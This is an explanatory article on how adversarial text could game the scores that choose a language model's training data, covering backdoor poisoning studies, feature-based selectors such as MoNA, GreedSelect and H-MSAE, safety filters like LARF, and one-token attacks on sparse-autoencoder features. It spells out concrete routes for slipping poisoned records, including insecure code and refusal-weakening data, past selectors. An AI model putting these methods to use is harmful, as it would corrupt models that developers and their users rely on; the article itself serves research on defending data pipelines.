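# How adversarial text can game the scores that select a language model's training data

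## What are data selection scores, and who gains from gaming them?

Data selection is the stage in building a language model when developers choose which of the available texts the model will learn from. They usually have more text than they want to use, because training on all of it is expensive and some of it makes the model worse. Web-scale datasets hold billions of items, too many for any staff to read, so a program gives each text a number, called a selection score, that determines whether the text is included. Gaming the score means writing text that gets a better number than a careful reader would give it.

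Developers select training data for two phases. In pretraining, the long first phase, the model learns to predict text from across the web. Fine-tuning is shorter and often uses instructions paired with good responses. Both phases depend heavily on text written by people the developers don't know.

### From pool to training set

Suppose a data vendor sends a developer a question about resetting a router, with an answer. The developer adds this record to a pool of records from public datasets, other vendors and synthetic generators. A procedure called the selector then scores the records in the pool and picks from them. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) divides this procedure into two parts. A utility function gives each text a number, such as the likelihood that it is a Wikipedia article, and a selection mechanism uses these numbers to decide which texts to select.

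One common way to select training data is to rank it. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studies a pipeline in which the selector scores every record and keeps the k highest, whatever their absolute scores. The developer then fine-tunes only on those records. This is called top-k selection, and k is the budget, which can also be expressed as a share of the pool. With a pool of 10,000 records and the 15% budget used in the paper's end-to-end experiments, the selector keeps 1,500 records and would drop the router record if it ranked 1,501st, however good it was.

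For web pages, developers often set a fixed score threshold instead. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) worked with the filters of Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. A small classifier gives each page a quality score, and the page is kept if it beats the threshold for its topic. An attacker who has the filters and their thresholds can work out whether a page will pass the filters before posting it. Under top-k selection, the cutoff is the score of the k-th best record, which depends on everyone else's records, so even an attacker with a perfect copy of the scoring model doesn't know the cutoff.

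Some selectors score each record by asking a language model to grade it. Others estimate how difficult the record is for a model, or how much training on it would help with some target task. A third group uses a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while reading a text. A feature is a direction in those numbers, or a single unit, that tends to respond to one recognisable property of the text, such as being legal prose. A selector can score texts by which features respond, usually using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of many thousands.

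A hostile vendor might add poison to the pool, meaning records intended to change the trained model's behaviour. The harmful content that a poison record is meant to teach the model is its payload. Ren and colleagues used three kinds of payload, all of which can look normal to a reader: refusals of harmless requests, false facts, and computer code with security holes.

### Scores that admit and scores that remove

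Developers score text for quality and usefulness, and keep the records that score high. They also score text for danger or toxicity, and remove the records that score high. An attacker therefore has to make poisoned text look better than it is to raise its quality score, or more harmless to lower its danger score.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used scores to remove documents from training data. They wanted an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, to lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons, so they tried to keep such text out of training. Their documents came from a web corpus that had already been filtered for quality, so each one had passed a score for inclusion before it was scored for removal.

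O'Brien and colleagues removed documents in two stages. They first checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on the sensitive topics. The 91.58% of pretraining documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in without further review. The rest could go on to a classifier, which read each document in chunks and estimated the probability that each chunk held the unwanted knowledge. If the probability for any chunk exceeded the threshold, they removed the whole document. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list had caught.

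The researchers set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, so a score of about 1% was enough to remove a document. They preferred losing harmless biology text to letting harmful text through. The filter removed about 5% of the documents in the annealing set, the smaller, higher-quality batch used at the end of pretraining, compared with 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5.

The filtering worked well on the measures the researchers chose. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch. On a benchmark of biology questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge, the filtered models fell to about chance level when they judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on unrelated subjects barely changed. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, but they could still use dangerous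 information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool.

These experiments attacked finished models. Nobody wrote biology text to evade the word list or score below the classifier's threshold, so the results cover only the removal of undisguised text. It is also less clear who would try to evade these filters. Someone who wants dangerous biology information from an open-weight model can put the missing text in the prompt, which is much easier than getting it into the pretraining data. Attackers have stronger motives to game the scores used to admit text, where they want to change what a model does for other people.

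### Who might do it, and what they know

Paid data suppliers are the best placed to game the scores because they write whole records and hand them over directly, often for fine-tuning, where datasets are small. Ren and colleagues assume that such a supplier cannot alter the selector, the training procedure or anyone else's records, and never learns which records the developer kept. But the supplier can have a replica of the selector, either a copy or a close imitation, and use it to compare drafts. They consider suppliers who see full scores while writing, only coarse grades, or no feedback at all. They also point out that suppliers already polish records to pass quality rubrics. A supplier who does this for money would look much the same to the developer as one who does it to plant insecure code.

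An author of web pages controls entire documents too, but has to wait for a crawler to collect them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two ways to avoid relying on chance. Many datasets circulate as lists of addresses without stored copies of the pages, so an attacker can buy a lapsed address that is still on a list and put new content there. The attacker can also edit a source such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot. With the first method, the new content appears after the list's compilers have chosen what to include, so it is never scored unless the people who download the dataset score it again. According to the paper, there were no known real attacks on web-scale datasets at the time.

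Someone who comments on other people's pages has the least control. Graf and colleagues consider an attacker who posts automatically on public comment forms, without access to a developer's code, data or model and without knowing which pages a crawler will visit. The quality filter scores the whole page, most of which someone else wrote, so the commenter cannot do much to raise the score, but a short comment on a good page may not lower it much either. Commenters and page authors can also only target pretraining, because ordinary web users cannot reach the later stages (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026).

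How much an attacker knows about the filters depends more on the developer's openness than on the attacker's position. The makers of open corpora such as Dolma 3 publish their sources and filtering tools, so even a commenter can run the exact filters. A supplier to a company that uses a published selection method can build a replica. Commercial laboratories may crawl and filter differently from the open projects, and outsiders may not know how. Evidence about these laboratories is the most limited, because Ren and colleagues do not study fully private selectors, and Graf and colleagues base their survival estimates on one public pipeline.

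### Why a few hundred documents are enough to worry about

Until recently, most researchers would have thought a commenter's few paragraphs too little to affect a model trained on hundreds of billions of words, because experiments on pretraining poison assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption the attacker needs more poison for a larger model, and eventually more than any plausible attacker could produce.

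Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while the model and its training data grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions, and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

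The poisoned documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger phrase appears in the prompt. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured success by comparing the perplexity of the output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. They counted a rise of 50 as a noticeable breakdown.

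The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data. Under the older assumption that an attacker must control 0.1% of the training data, the attack would have required about 260 million tokens, roughly 600 times as many.

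The pattern also held for backdoors that did something other than produce gibberish. When the team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, the number of poisoned examples again predicted success better than their share of the data. The same was true in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

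The figure of 250 is for planting a simple backdoor in a freshly pretrained model, and it does not show how much poison it would take to corrupt a deployed one. Thirteen billion parameters is small by current standards, and Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the trend holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour such as writing flawed code. More clean training after the poison gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives a commercial model's safety training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* examines whether such poison can still make a finished AI agent take a harmful action.

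### Getting past the selector

Souly and colleagues put the 250 poisoned documents straight into the training data, without a selector having to choose them. That was reasonable for the question they were asking, and most poisoning research does the same. Ren and colleagues observe that studies of data selection, in turn, assume that everyone who contributes to the pool is honest. Neither body of research considered an attacker who has to write poisoned text that a selector will choose.

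That attacker needs 250 poisoned documents to reach the final corpus. Graf and colleagues note that if each document has a probability p of surviving, the attacker must plant n/p documents to get n into the corpus. If one in a hundred survives, the attacker must plant 25,000 to get 250 through. Anthropic makes a similar point in defence of publishing the result, saying that attackers were held back mainly by the difficulty of getting their text included. It adds that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

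A selector can therefore be an obstacle to the attacker, but it can also help. If a pool of 10,000 records contains 100 poisoned ones, a random draw of 1,500 would keep about 15 of them, or 1% of the training set, the same share as in the pool. If all 100 score well enough to be selected, their share rises to 6.7%. The enrichment factor is the poisoned share of the training set divided by the poisoned share of the pool, which is 6.7 here. Any value above 1 means that selection has concentrated the poison. If the attack depends on the number of poisoned records, as it did for the simple backdoors, selection does harm by keeping 100 of them when a random draw would keep about 15. For payloads with no trigger, such as false facts, the share may matter too, in which case the developer has made things worse by discarding so much clean data.

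An attacker's text must score well and still teach the model the payload during training. Ren and colleagues found that these goals conflict, since revising a record to raise its score tends to remove the payload. How much they conflict surely depends on the payload. Quality filters are designed to catch pages that trail off into random tokens, but a clear, well-organised answer to a programming question, with one unsafe line in the code, may contain nothing that would lower its quality score.

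## How does a score built from a model's internal features choose training data?

These selectors run a language model over every record in the pool and compute a score from the model's activations, ignoring the text it would have generated. A supplier who wants a better score therefore has to write text that changes those activations, and which activations matter depends on the scoring method. Some selectors compare a record's features with those of a target task, while others look for features that the records chosen so far lack.

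### From an activation to a sparse code

Each layer of the model produces an activation for every token, typically a list of several thousand numbers. Single units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to unrelated things. *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations* (Ma, Shang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds both to academic citations and to the format of web requests. If a selector compares activations directly, two records with nothing in common can look similar because both activate such units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reduces this problem by keeping only a few features active at once.

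The SAE's encoder computes z = φ(Wh + b), where h is the activation and z is the sparse code. W has one row per feature, and multiplying it by h measures how strongly the activation points along each row. Adding b shifts each result up or down, so some features need a stronger match than others to become active. The function φ then sets most of the results to zero. A ReLU zeroes every negative number, while TopK keeps the K largest numbers and zeroes the rest.

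Suppose Wh + b comes to 2.1, −0.4, 0.3, 1.2, −1.0 and 0.1 for six features. A ReLU leaves four features active, while TopK with K = 2 leaves only the first and the fourth. Under TopK, a feature can drop out of the code because other features' values rise, even if its own match with the activation hasn't changed.

To train an SAE, researchers attach a decoder that rebuilds h from z, and adjust the encoder and decoder until the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Nobody specifies in advance what the features should mean. The selector needs only the encoder. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses an SAE with 131,072 features, of which at most 128 can be active for any one token. Its method for scoring records also ignores any feature whose activation is 10 or less.

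### Choosing records that resemble a target

Ma and colleagues designed MoNA to find the records in a large general pool that would help most with one task, given only a few examples of that task. MoNA runs Llama 3 8B on each record and takes every token's activation at the second-to-last layer. A public SAE turns each activation into a code with at most 192 active features. MoNA then averages the codes over all the tokens, so a record of any length becomes one vector giving the average strength of each feature.

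The examples of the target task go through the same steps, and MoNA averages their vectors into a single target profile. The number of examples ranged from 9, for a multilingual question-answering test, to 285, for a test of general knowledge. MoNA compares each record with the profile by a measure called generalised Jaccard similarity:

similarity = Σ min(record, target) / Σ max(record, target)

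The numerator sums the smaller of the two values for each feature, and the denominator sums the larger. Identical vectors score 1, and vectors with no active feature in common score 0. MoNA ranks the pool by this score and keeps the top 5%.

When Ma and colleagues added up the codes across tokens instead of averaging them, the selector favoured records about as long as the target examples, and results were worse on all five tasks they tried. With averaging, length doesn't matter in itself, and the selector often chose records much longer than the examples.

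MoNA was tested on a pool of one million instruction records and another of 270,000. On the larger pool, Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on MoNA's selection averaged 55.75 over five benchmarks, compared with 52.69 for a random 5% and 54.23 for the whole pool. About 60% of the gain over random selection came from one school mathematics benchmark. On the smaller pool, MoNA beat random selection by about one point, while all seven competing selectors did worse than random, as did a version of MoNA that used the layer's raw activations without an SAE. When the selection budget rose to 10%, MoNA's lead over random selection shrank to 0.28 points.

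In ordinary data, the similarity score helps identify useful training records. A model fine-tuned on the records most similar to the target scored 67.93 in mathematics, compared with 33.06 for one fine-tuned on the least similar. It is less clear how much this benefit depends on using a model's internal features. On Llama 2 13B, a classic search formula that only matches words averaged 46.18, close to MoNA's 46.65 and well above the 41.72 for random selection.

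### Choosing records that add something new

Selecting records by similarity can fill the budget with many of the same kind. Yang and colleagues focused on avoiding repetition, and used SAE features to measure how diverse a selection is. Their method for small budgets, SAE-GreedSelect, goes through the pool from the longest instruction to the shortest and keeps a set of the features it has collected. It accepts a record only if the record activates at least one feature outside the set. If it reaches the end of the pool before filling the budget, it empties the set and starts again on the records it skipped.

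A second method, SAE-SimScale, is meant for larger budgets and accepts a record if it activates fewer than 80% of the features collected so far. Taken literally, this test soon stops rejecting anything, because no single record activates 80% of a large collection. The method would then do little more than select the longest instructions. But in the experiments it scored quite differently from a baseline that selects the longest instructions, so the code may not match the published rule.

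Yang and colleagues selected 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 records from pools of 52,000 and 70,000, and fine-tuned mainly Llama 2 13B. They measured how often the model followed instructions that a program can check, such as using a given word three times. With 3,000 records from the larger pool, GreedSelect scored 50.96 on the most lenient measure, a rival method that counts the intentions behind instructions scored 46.16, and training on the whole pool scored 52.04. But with 5,000 records from the smaller pool, GreedSelect scored 38.97, while selecting the longest instructions scored 41.97. The gains are hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't include random selection.

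*H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides something close to the missing baseline by rerunning both methods with 50,000 records from its own pool. On a model with 4 billion parameters, GreedSelect averaged 55.74 and SimScale about 56.45, against 55.54 for a single run of random selection. The differences on a smaller model were also under one point. The test came from a competitor and used far more records than GreedSelect was designed to select, but it gives little reason to think that counting new features on its own beats random selection.

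Cui and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how well a selection covers each feature. They use Qwen3-8B to turn each conversation into one activation vector and train a nested SAE on these vectors. The SAE learns to reconstruct each vector using only its first 1,024 features, using its first 4,096, and using all 16,384. This encourages the early features to represent broad concepts and the later ones to represent narrow concepts. A narrow feature's parents are the broader features that tend to be active on the same conversations. A conversation that activates the narrow feature also receives partial credit for its parents.

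For each feature, H-MSAE adds up the activations of the records chosen so far, giving more weight to records that a trained grader rates highly. It then raises each total to the power of 0.85 and values the whole selection as a weighted sum of the results. Because the power is below 1, a record adds less for a feature that earlier records already activate. The discount is mild. If every record activates a feature equally, the tenth still adds about 61% as much as the first, and the hundredth about 43%.

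The selector adds one record at each of 50,000 steps. It draws at most 43 candidates at random and keeps the one that adds most to the score. It also divides the pool into 40 bands by length and gives each band a quota, because the grader scores short records higher. With about 930,000 eligible records, a typical one is drawn only two or three times and roughly one in ten is never drawn, so even a perfectly written poisoned record could be left out.

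The table gives average benchmark scores from Ma and colleagues and from Cui and colleagues. The two groups used different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Selector | Pool and budget | Model trained | Random selection | Selector's choice | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoNA (Ma and colleagues) | 1 million, 5% | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.69 | 55.75 | 54.23 |
| MoNA | 1 million, 5% | OLMo 7B | 26.26 | 32.42 | 32.62 |
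| MoNA | 1 million, 5% | Llama 2 13B | 41.72 | 46.65 | 45.64 |
| MoNA | 270,000, 5% | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.08 | 67.20 | 67.19 |
| H-MSAE (Cui and colleagues) | 939,000, 50,000 records | Qwen3 1.7B | 43.33 | 46.31 | 44.68 |
| H-MSAE | 939,000, 50,000 records | Qwen3 4B | 55.54 | 58.18 | 57.15 |
| H-MSAE | 939,000, 50,000 records | Qwen3 8B | 57.33 | 61.61 | 56.51 |
| H-MSAE | 939,000, 50,000 records | Llama 3.1 8B | 50.31 | 51.83 | 53.59 |

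The H-MSAE figures come from single runs and mix the effect of the features with that of the grader. A more careful test on Qwen3 4B used three runs per method and the same length quotas throughout. Random selection averaged 56.64, the grader alone 58.14, and the full method 58.86, so feature coverage added 0.72 points to the grader's result. In a single run on Qwen3 8B, however, coverage without the grader reached 60.54, closing most of the gap between random selection and the full method. The two signals seem to overlap a good deal, and a supplier whose text H-MSAE scores could raise either one.

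Other selectors discount repetition more steeply. *Hierarchical Data Selection via Manifold Coverage and Sparse Feature Coverage* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides a feature's contribution by one plus the number of chosen records that already activate it, so the tenth record to activate a feature gets a tenth of the credit the first got. It also averages over all the features active in a record, so a record can't raise its score just by touching on many subjects. On a pool of instructions with images, selecting 10% by feature coverage, without the paper's initial grouping of the pool, reached 101.44% of the whole pool's performance, compared with 95.30% for a random 10%.

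*Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses a new subset in every pass over the data, mostly for image classifiers. The method favors examples with common features early in training and examples with rare features later. In the rarity score, a feature that only one example activates contributes 1, while a feature shared by a thousand examples contributes 0.001 to each. An attacker would need just one or two very unusual features to make an example rank highly. A penalty for repeated use eventually lowers the example's rank, but only after the model has trained on it.

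### Four records under two rules

An invented example illustrates the difference between similarity and coverage. The pool holds four records, the budget is two, and the SAE has six features. The developer wants a model that helps people with their home internet, so the target profile has high values for home networks and numbered steps and a small one for program code. The numbers are average activations, and the records are listed from longest instruction to shortest.

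| | Target | A: resetting a router | B: changing a Wi-Fi password | C: a Python script | D: a poem about soup for a cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home networks | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Numbered steps | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Program code | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Cooking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Illness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Verse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Similarity to target** | | 6/8 = 0.75 | 5/8 = 0.63 | 2/12 = 0.17 | 0/16 = 0 |
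| **New features at its turn** | | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3, if reached |

For record A, the smaller values add up to 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 and the larger ones to 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so its similarity is 6/8 = 0.75. Ranking by similarity keeps A and B. GreedSelect (ignoring its activation threshold) also starts with A, but it skips B because both of B's features are already in the set. It then adds C, which has a new feature for program code, and stops because the budget is full. The poem would have added more new features than any other record, but it has the shortest instruction, so GreedSelect doesn't reach it before the budget runs out.

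Suppose the Python script has a security hole and the supplier wants a model to learn from it. GreedSelect takes the script as it is. To get it past the similarity rule, the supplier has to change the script's overlap with the target profile. Rewriting it as a guide to managing a router with a script might raise the home networks and numbered steps features to 3 each, for a similarity of 7/12, or 0.58. The script would still lose to record B, because its code feature is 5 and the target's is only 1.

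The supplier could then surround the script with more ordinary advice about routers. If that brings the averages to 4, 3 and 3, the similarity becomes 8/10, and the poisoned record ranks first. The extra text lowers the average for the code feature while leaving all the code in place. This is a weakness of averaging over tokens, which MoNA needs for good results on honest data. Raising the home networks average above 4 would reduce the similarity, because any amount above the target's level adds only to the denominator.

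If the payload is instead a false claim in the Wi-Fi record, the similarity rule accepts the record unchanged and GreedSelect skips it. To get it past GreedSelect, the supplier must make it activate a feature that no previously accepted record has activated. Comparing the password to a secret recipe might be enough to activate the cooking feature, and B would then take C's place without becoming more useful to the developer. The supplier can also lengthen the instruction, which requires no knowledge of the SAE. GreedSelect starts with an empty set, so it always accepts the record with the longest instruction in the pool, provided that the record activates at least one feature.

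A supplier can calculate a record's similarity without seeing anyone else's data if they have the model, the SAE and a good guess at the target examples. Ma and colleagues used a public SAE and examples from public benchmarks, so their selector would be easy to replicate. A developer could keep the target examples private. An outside supplier can only estimate a record's coverage score, because it depends on which records the selector has already accepted.

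Selecting for coverage also helps the defender when the attacker needs many poisoned records, such as the 250 that planted a simple backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. A hundred near-copies of the rewritten script would all have a similarity of about 0.80, and top-k selection would keep them all if the budget allowed. GreedSelect would accept one and skip the rest until its next pass through the pool, unless the supplier gave each copy a new feature of its own. H-MSAE's mild discount would do much less to stop the copies, and the steeper discount used by Sun and colleagues would do more. These predictions follow from the formulas, but the papers that introduced these selectors did not test them with dishonest suppliers. The predictions also assume that a supplier can change chosen features by rewording a text, which would need to be tested experimentally.

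### Using activations to remove records

Activations can also be used to score how dangerous a training record is. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for records that seem harmless but weaken a model's refusals when a developer fine-tunes on them. Their method, LARF, uses the raw activations of one layer, without an SAE. To choose the layer, they scaled each candidate layer's weights up and down by 10% and 20% and measured the change in how many requests the model refused. The 13th layer had the largest effect in Llama 3 and 3.1, and the 18th in Qwen2.5.

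They then collected harmful requests and paired each one with a compliant answer and with a refusal. At the chosen layer, they averaged the activations at the end of the text separately for the compliant and refusing pairs. A record's danger score is its similarity to the compliant average minus its similarity to the refusing average. Because both sets contain the same requests, the subtraction should cancel much of the effect of their subject matter and leave the difference between complying and refusing.

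The records chosen by the score did affect safety. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 3.5% of the requests in one benchmark. After fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring records of a common instruction dataset, it did so for 39%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 random records instead raised the figure to 18.5%, and using the 1,000 lowest-scoring records lowered it to zero.

Removing the high-scoring records from a larger set had a smaller effect. Li and colleagues dropped the 2,000 highest-scoring records from each set of 10,000. When Llama 3.1 was trained on the filtered programming data, 10.25% of its answers received the worst harm rating, compared with 14.5% for the random baseline. With mathematics data, the figure was 14.5% for both. Performance on the intended tasks hardly changed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of safety.

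To get past LARF, a supplier has to lower a record's score by moving the activation at the end of the record away from those of the compliant answers and towards those of the refusals. Rewriting a long list as a short paragraph might do this. Point-by-point lists made up about 28% of answers in the whole dataset, but between 52% and 87% of the 1,000 highest-scoring records, depending on the model. Li and colleagues did not try such rewriting. They suspect that the long lists themselves help weaken a model's tendency to refuse, and if so, the rewritten record would also do less harm.

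## How far can small changes of wording move those features?

A supplier can change a record's SAE features only by changing its words. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (not the team that developed LARF) measured how far changing one token can move such features in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They had in mind a developer who monitors a model's features for signs of a harmful request, and a user who alters a word to disguise the request. Their experiments did not involve selecting training data, but they are the most direct evidence on whether someone can move chosen features by editing text.

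### How the test worked

The researchers tried untargeted attacks, which make a text's features as different as possible from the originals, and targeted attacks, which make them resemble the features of an unrelated text. Gaming MoNA's similarity score would require a targeted attack, because the record has to gain the features of the target task.

Li and colleagues ran both kinds on whole sets of features and on single features. For whole sets, they listed the k most active features of each text and measured the overlap between the lists:

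overlap = number of features on both lists / k

Here, k is the number of features that the unrelated text activates. Suppose a sports headline activates 50 features, and 14 of them are also among the 50 most active for a business headline. The overlap is 14/50, or 28%. The measure doesn't include how strongly each feature responds. An attack on a single feature succeeded if it switched an inactive feature on or an active one off.

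A model's vocabulary contains more than 100,000 tokens, so trying every replacement would be slow. The team adapted a gradient-guided search that other researchers had developed to make models produce harmful output. Gradients roughly estimate which replacements would move the features in the desired direction. The search tries some of the promising ones, measures their actual effect, keeps the best and repeats. It needs full access to the model and the SAE, so a supplier could use it only if the developer relied on public ones or the supplier had a good replica.

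The search replaced each token of a text in turn and also tried adding one token at the end, so a text of 15 tokens contributed 16 attempts. Li and colleagues reported the average over all these positions. An attacker would use only the position that worked best and could change more than one token, so the published averages understate what a determined attacker could do.

The models were Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B. The Gemma SAEs had between about 16,000 and 131,000 features, each with its own activation threshold. The Llama SAE had about 131,000 features and used TopK. The texts were short and came from four datasets.

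| Dataset | Text to alter | Unrelated text | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful request | Harmless question | 10 to 20 tokens |
| AG News | Business headline | Sports headline | 5 to 10 tokens |
| SST2 | Positive phrase from a film review | Negative phrase from a film review | 10 to 20 tokens |
| Art & Science | Sentence about art or the humanities | Sentence about science or technology | 20 to 30 tokens |

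The team used 200 pairs of texts for each combination of dataset, model and SAE. Each pair's overlap started below 30%, or below 35% for Gemma2-2B. They added a short prompt about the subject of the sentence to the end of each text and read the features at the last token. The model is about to name the subject there, so its activation should hold something like a summary of the text.

### What one token could do

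The main results are for Gemma2-9B with the largest SAE, on the harmful requests. A one-token change nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. Untargeted attacks reduced overlap with the original text to roughly 20–30%. Other models and datasets showed similar trends.

Replacing "sales" with "defenses" in the headline "Federated sales decline in August" raised its overlap with a sports headline about the runner El Guerrouj from 27.1% to 61.3%. Most of the published examples look stranger. Nothing required the altered text to read naturally, so the search often used fragments of program code or words from other languages. In a headline about Office Depot's profits, it replaced "Depot" with the name of a programming component, and the altered headline had an overlap of only 23.8% with the original.

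The attack could manipulate over 60% of the chosen single features, and about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. It consistently failed to switch on the features that were least active in the original text. Li and colleagues suspect that many of these are dead features, which no text activates. In the targeted tests, by contrast, each chosen feature was active for one text of the pair and inactive for the other, so some text could certainly change it.

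These results used the last token, but the team also tested features at other positions in a text. They picked several features with clear labels in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, and took the sentences that activated them most strongly. They measured each feature at the word where it was active, with no added prompt. Changing a different word still switched the feature off. The effect is therefore possible at other positions, but the published examples cover only two features, too few to show how common it is.

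Text optimised against one model also moved another model's features, though less. A supplier with an imperfect replica would therefore probably lose some, but not all, control over the features. This comparison was possible only for whole sets of features, because the individual features of one model's SAE do not correspond to those of another's.

Targeted attacks reached lower overlaps in deeper layers, partly because the overlaps started lower there, while untargeted attacks became more effective. MoNA uses the second-to-last layer, and a supplier would have to match a target, so the main results may somewhat overstate how well an attack on MoNA would work.

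### Why ordinary rewording also changes features

The same study also ran a test without any search, in which GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 versions of each text with one token replaced by a synonym. On average, the new versions kept 66% to 73% of their overlap with the original, depending on the model and SAE. A single synonym therefore removed about 30% of the overlap, but it didn't switch any of the chosen single features on or off.

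These two results are compatible because the features chosen for this test were extreme cases. Li and colleagues tried to switch off the features that were most active in the original text, or switch on the least active ones. The overlap also counts features that only just made the list, and a small shift is enough to remove them.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in TopK SAEs in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, mostly on GPT-2, a small, old model. They paraphrased texts and checked which features stayed active. They also grouped the active features by how far they were above the cutoff. Paraphrasing switched off 94.1% of the features in the group closest to the cutoff and 0.6% of those in the farthest group.

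Rare features, which Huang and colleagues defined as those active in 0.5% to 5% of activations, were the least likely to survive a paraphrase. Their survival rate fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as the number of features the SAE could keep active rose from 32 to 128. Allowing more features made the SAE better at rebuilding the activation, but it also put more features close to the cutoff. Features active at least half the time survived in more than 95% of cases.

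When they varied the SAE's width (its total number of features) separately, it made little difference. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found that average reliability fell as width increased across seven kinds of SAE. They tested features on newly written texts that resembled the ones known to activate them, and many features that looked meaningful failed to respond. Human reviewers confirmed that the new texts were similar. The two groups disagree about the role of width, but both found that a feature with a clear label can miss text that fits the label.

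How much this instability matters to a selector depends on the weight it gives to weak and rare features. MoNA's similarity score adds up activation strengths, so gaining or losing a feature near the cutoff changes the score little. Rewording should therefore affect the score less than it affects which features are active. A coverage score that rewards rare features is more sensitive to wording, and two honest phrasings of the same answer could receive quite different scores. GreedSelect ignores weak activations, which probably removes some of this noise. A supplier could still write a record in several ways and submit the version that activated the most rare features.

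### Did the model's own activations change?

The features might change because the SAE misrepresents an activation that has hardly changed, or because the model itself represents the text differently. To distinguish these explanations, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use the dense activations without an SAE. Each probe detected the broad property of its dataset, such as whether a request was harmful or whether a headline was about business. All were at least 90% accurate on the original texts.

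The team then gave each probe 600 altered texts. For Gemma2-2B on the film reviews, the rate at which the probe missed the property rose by 4.5 percentage points. In the other eleven combinations of model and dataset, the increase was at most 2.3 points, and in four there was none. The dense activations still held the broad meaning of the text after its SAE features had changed.

This is good evidence that the model still represented what the text was about, but weak evidence that dense activations are harder to manipulate. The search chose tokens for their effect on the SAE features, not on the probes. The probes' task was also easier, because a harmful request usually remains harmful after one word changes. The overlap measure counts many narrower features, some of which may depend on that word.

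Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that optimised inputs can also fool detectors that use dense activations. A developer therefore can't assume that LARF is safe from manipulation just because it scores dense activations at the end of each record instead of SAE features.

### From moving a feature to getting a record selected

Language models such as Llama process text from left to right, so changing a word can affect activations only at that word's position and later ones. Li and colleagues measured the features at the end of the text, where a change to any word could have an effect. MoNA instead averages features over every token in a training record, which may be hundreds of tokens long, so a changed word affects the result only if it shifts that average.

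In the invented Python script example, the supplier needed to raise the average for the home networks feature from 0 to 3. If the record has 300 tokens, the total over all positions has to rise by 900. One changed word could do this only if it strongly activated the feature across most of the later positions. Nobody has measured how far the effect of a changed word spreads through a long record, but averaging should make the one-token attack much weaker.

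Other ways of combining tokens offer less protection. A single token can set a feature's maximum, however long the record is. A supplier could therefore gain more from one strange word if a selector used the maximum, or counted a feature as covered once any token activated it. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) describes a method that records both the average and the maximum of each feature, separately for the prompt and the solution. It uses these values to order training examples, but selects the examples by a different measure, based on gradients.

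Even a large change in features may leave a record far below the cutoff for selection. If both texts activate k features, all equally strongly, MoNA's similarity score is overlap / (2 − overlap). In one published example, overlap with the unrelated text rose from about 29% to 58%, which would raise the similarity from 0.17 to 0.41. But the pairs were chosen for having little in common, and unaltered records about the target task would overlap with the target examples much more from the start. With a pool of a million records and a budget of 5%, the altered record has to outrank about 950,000 others.

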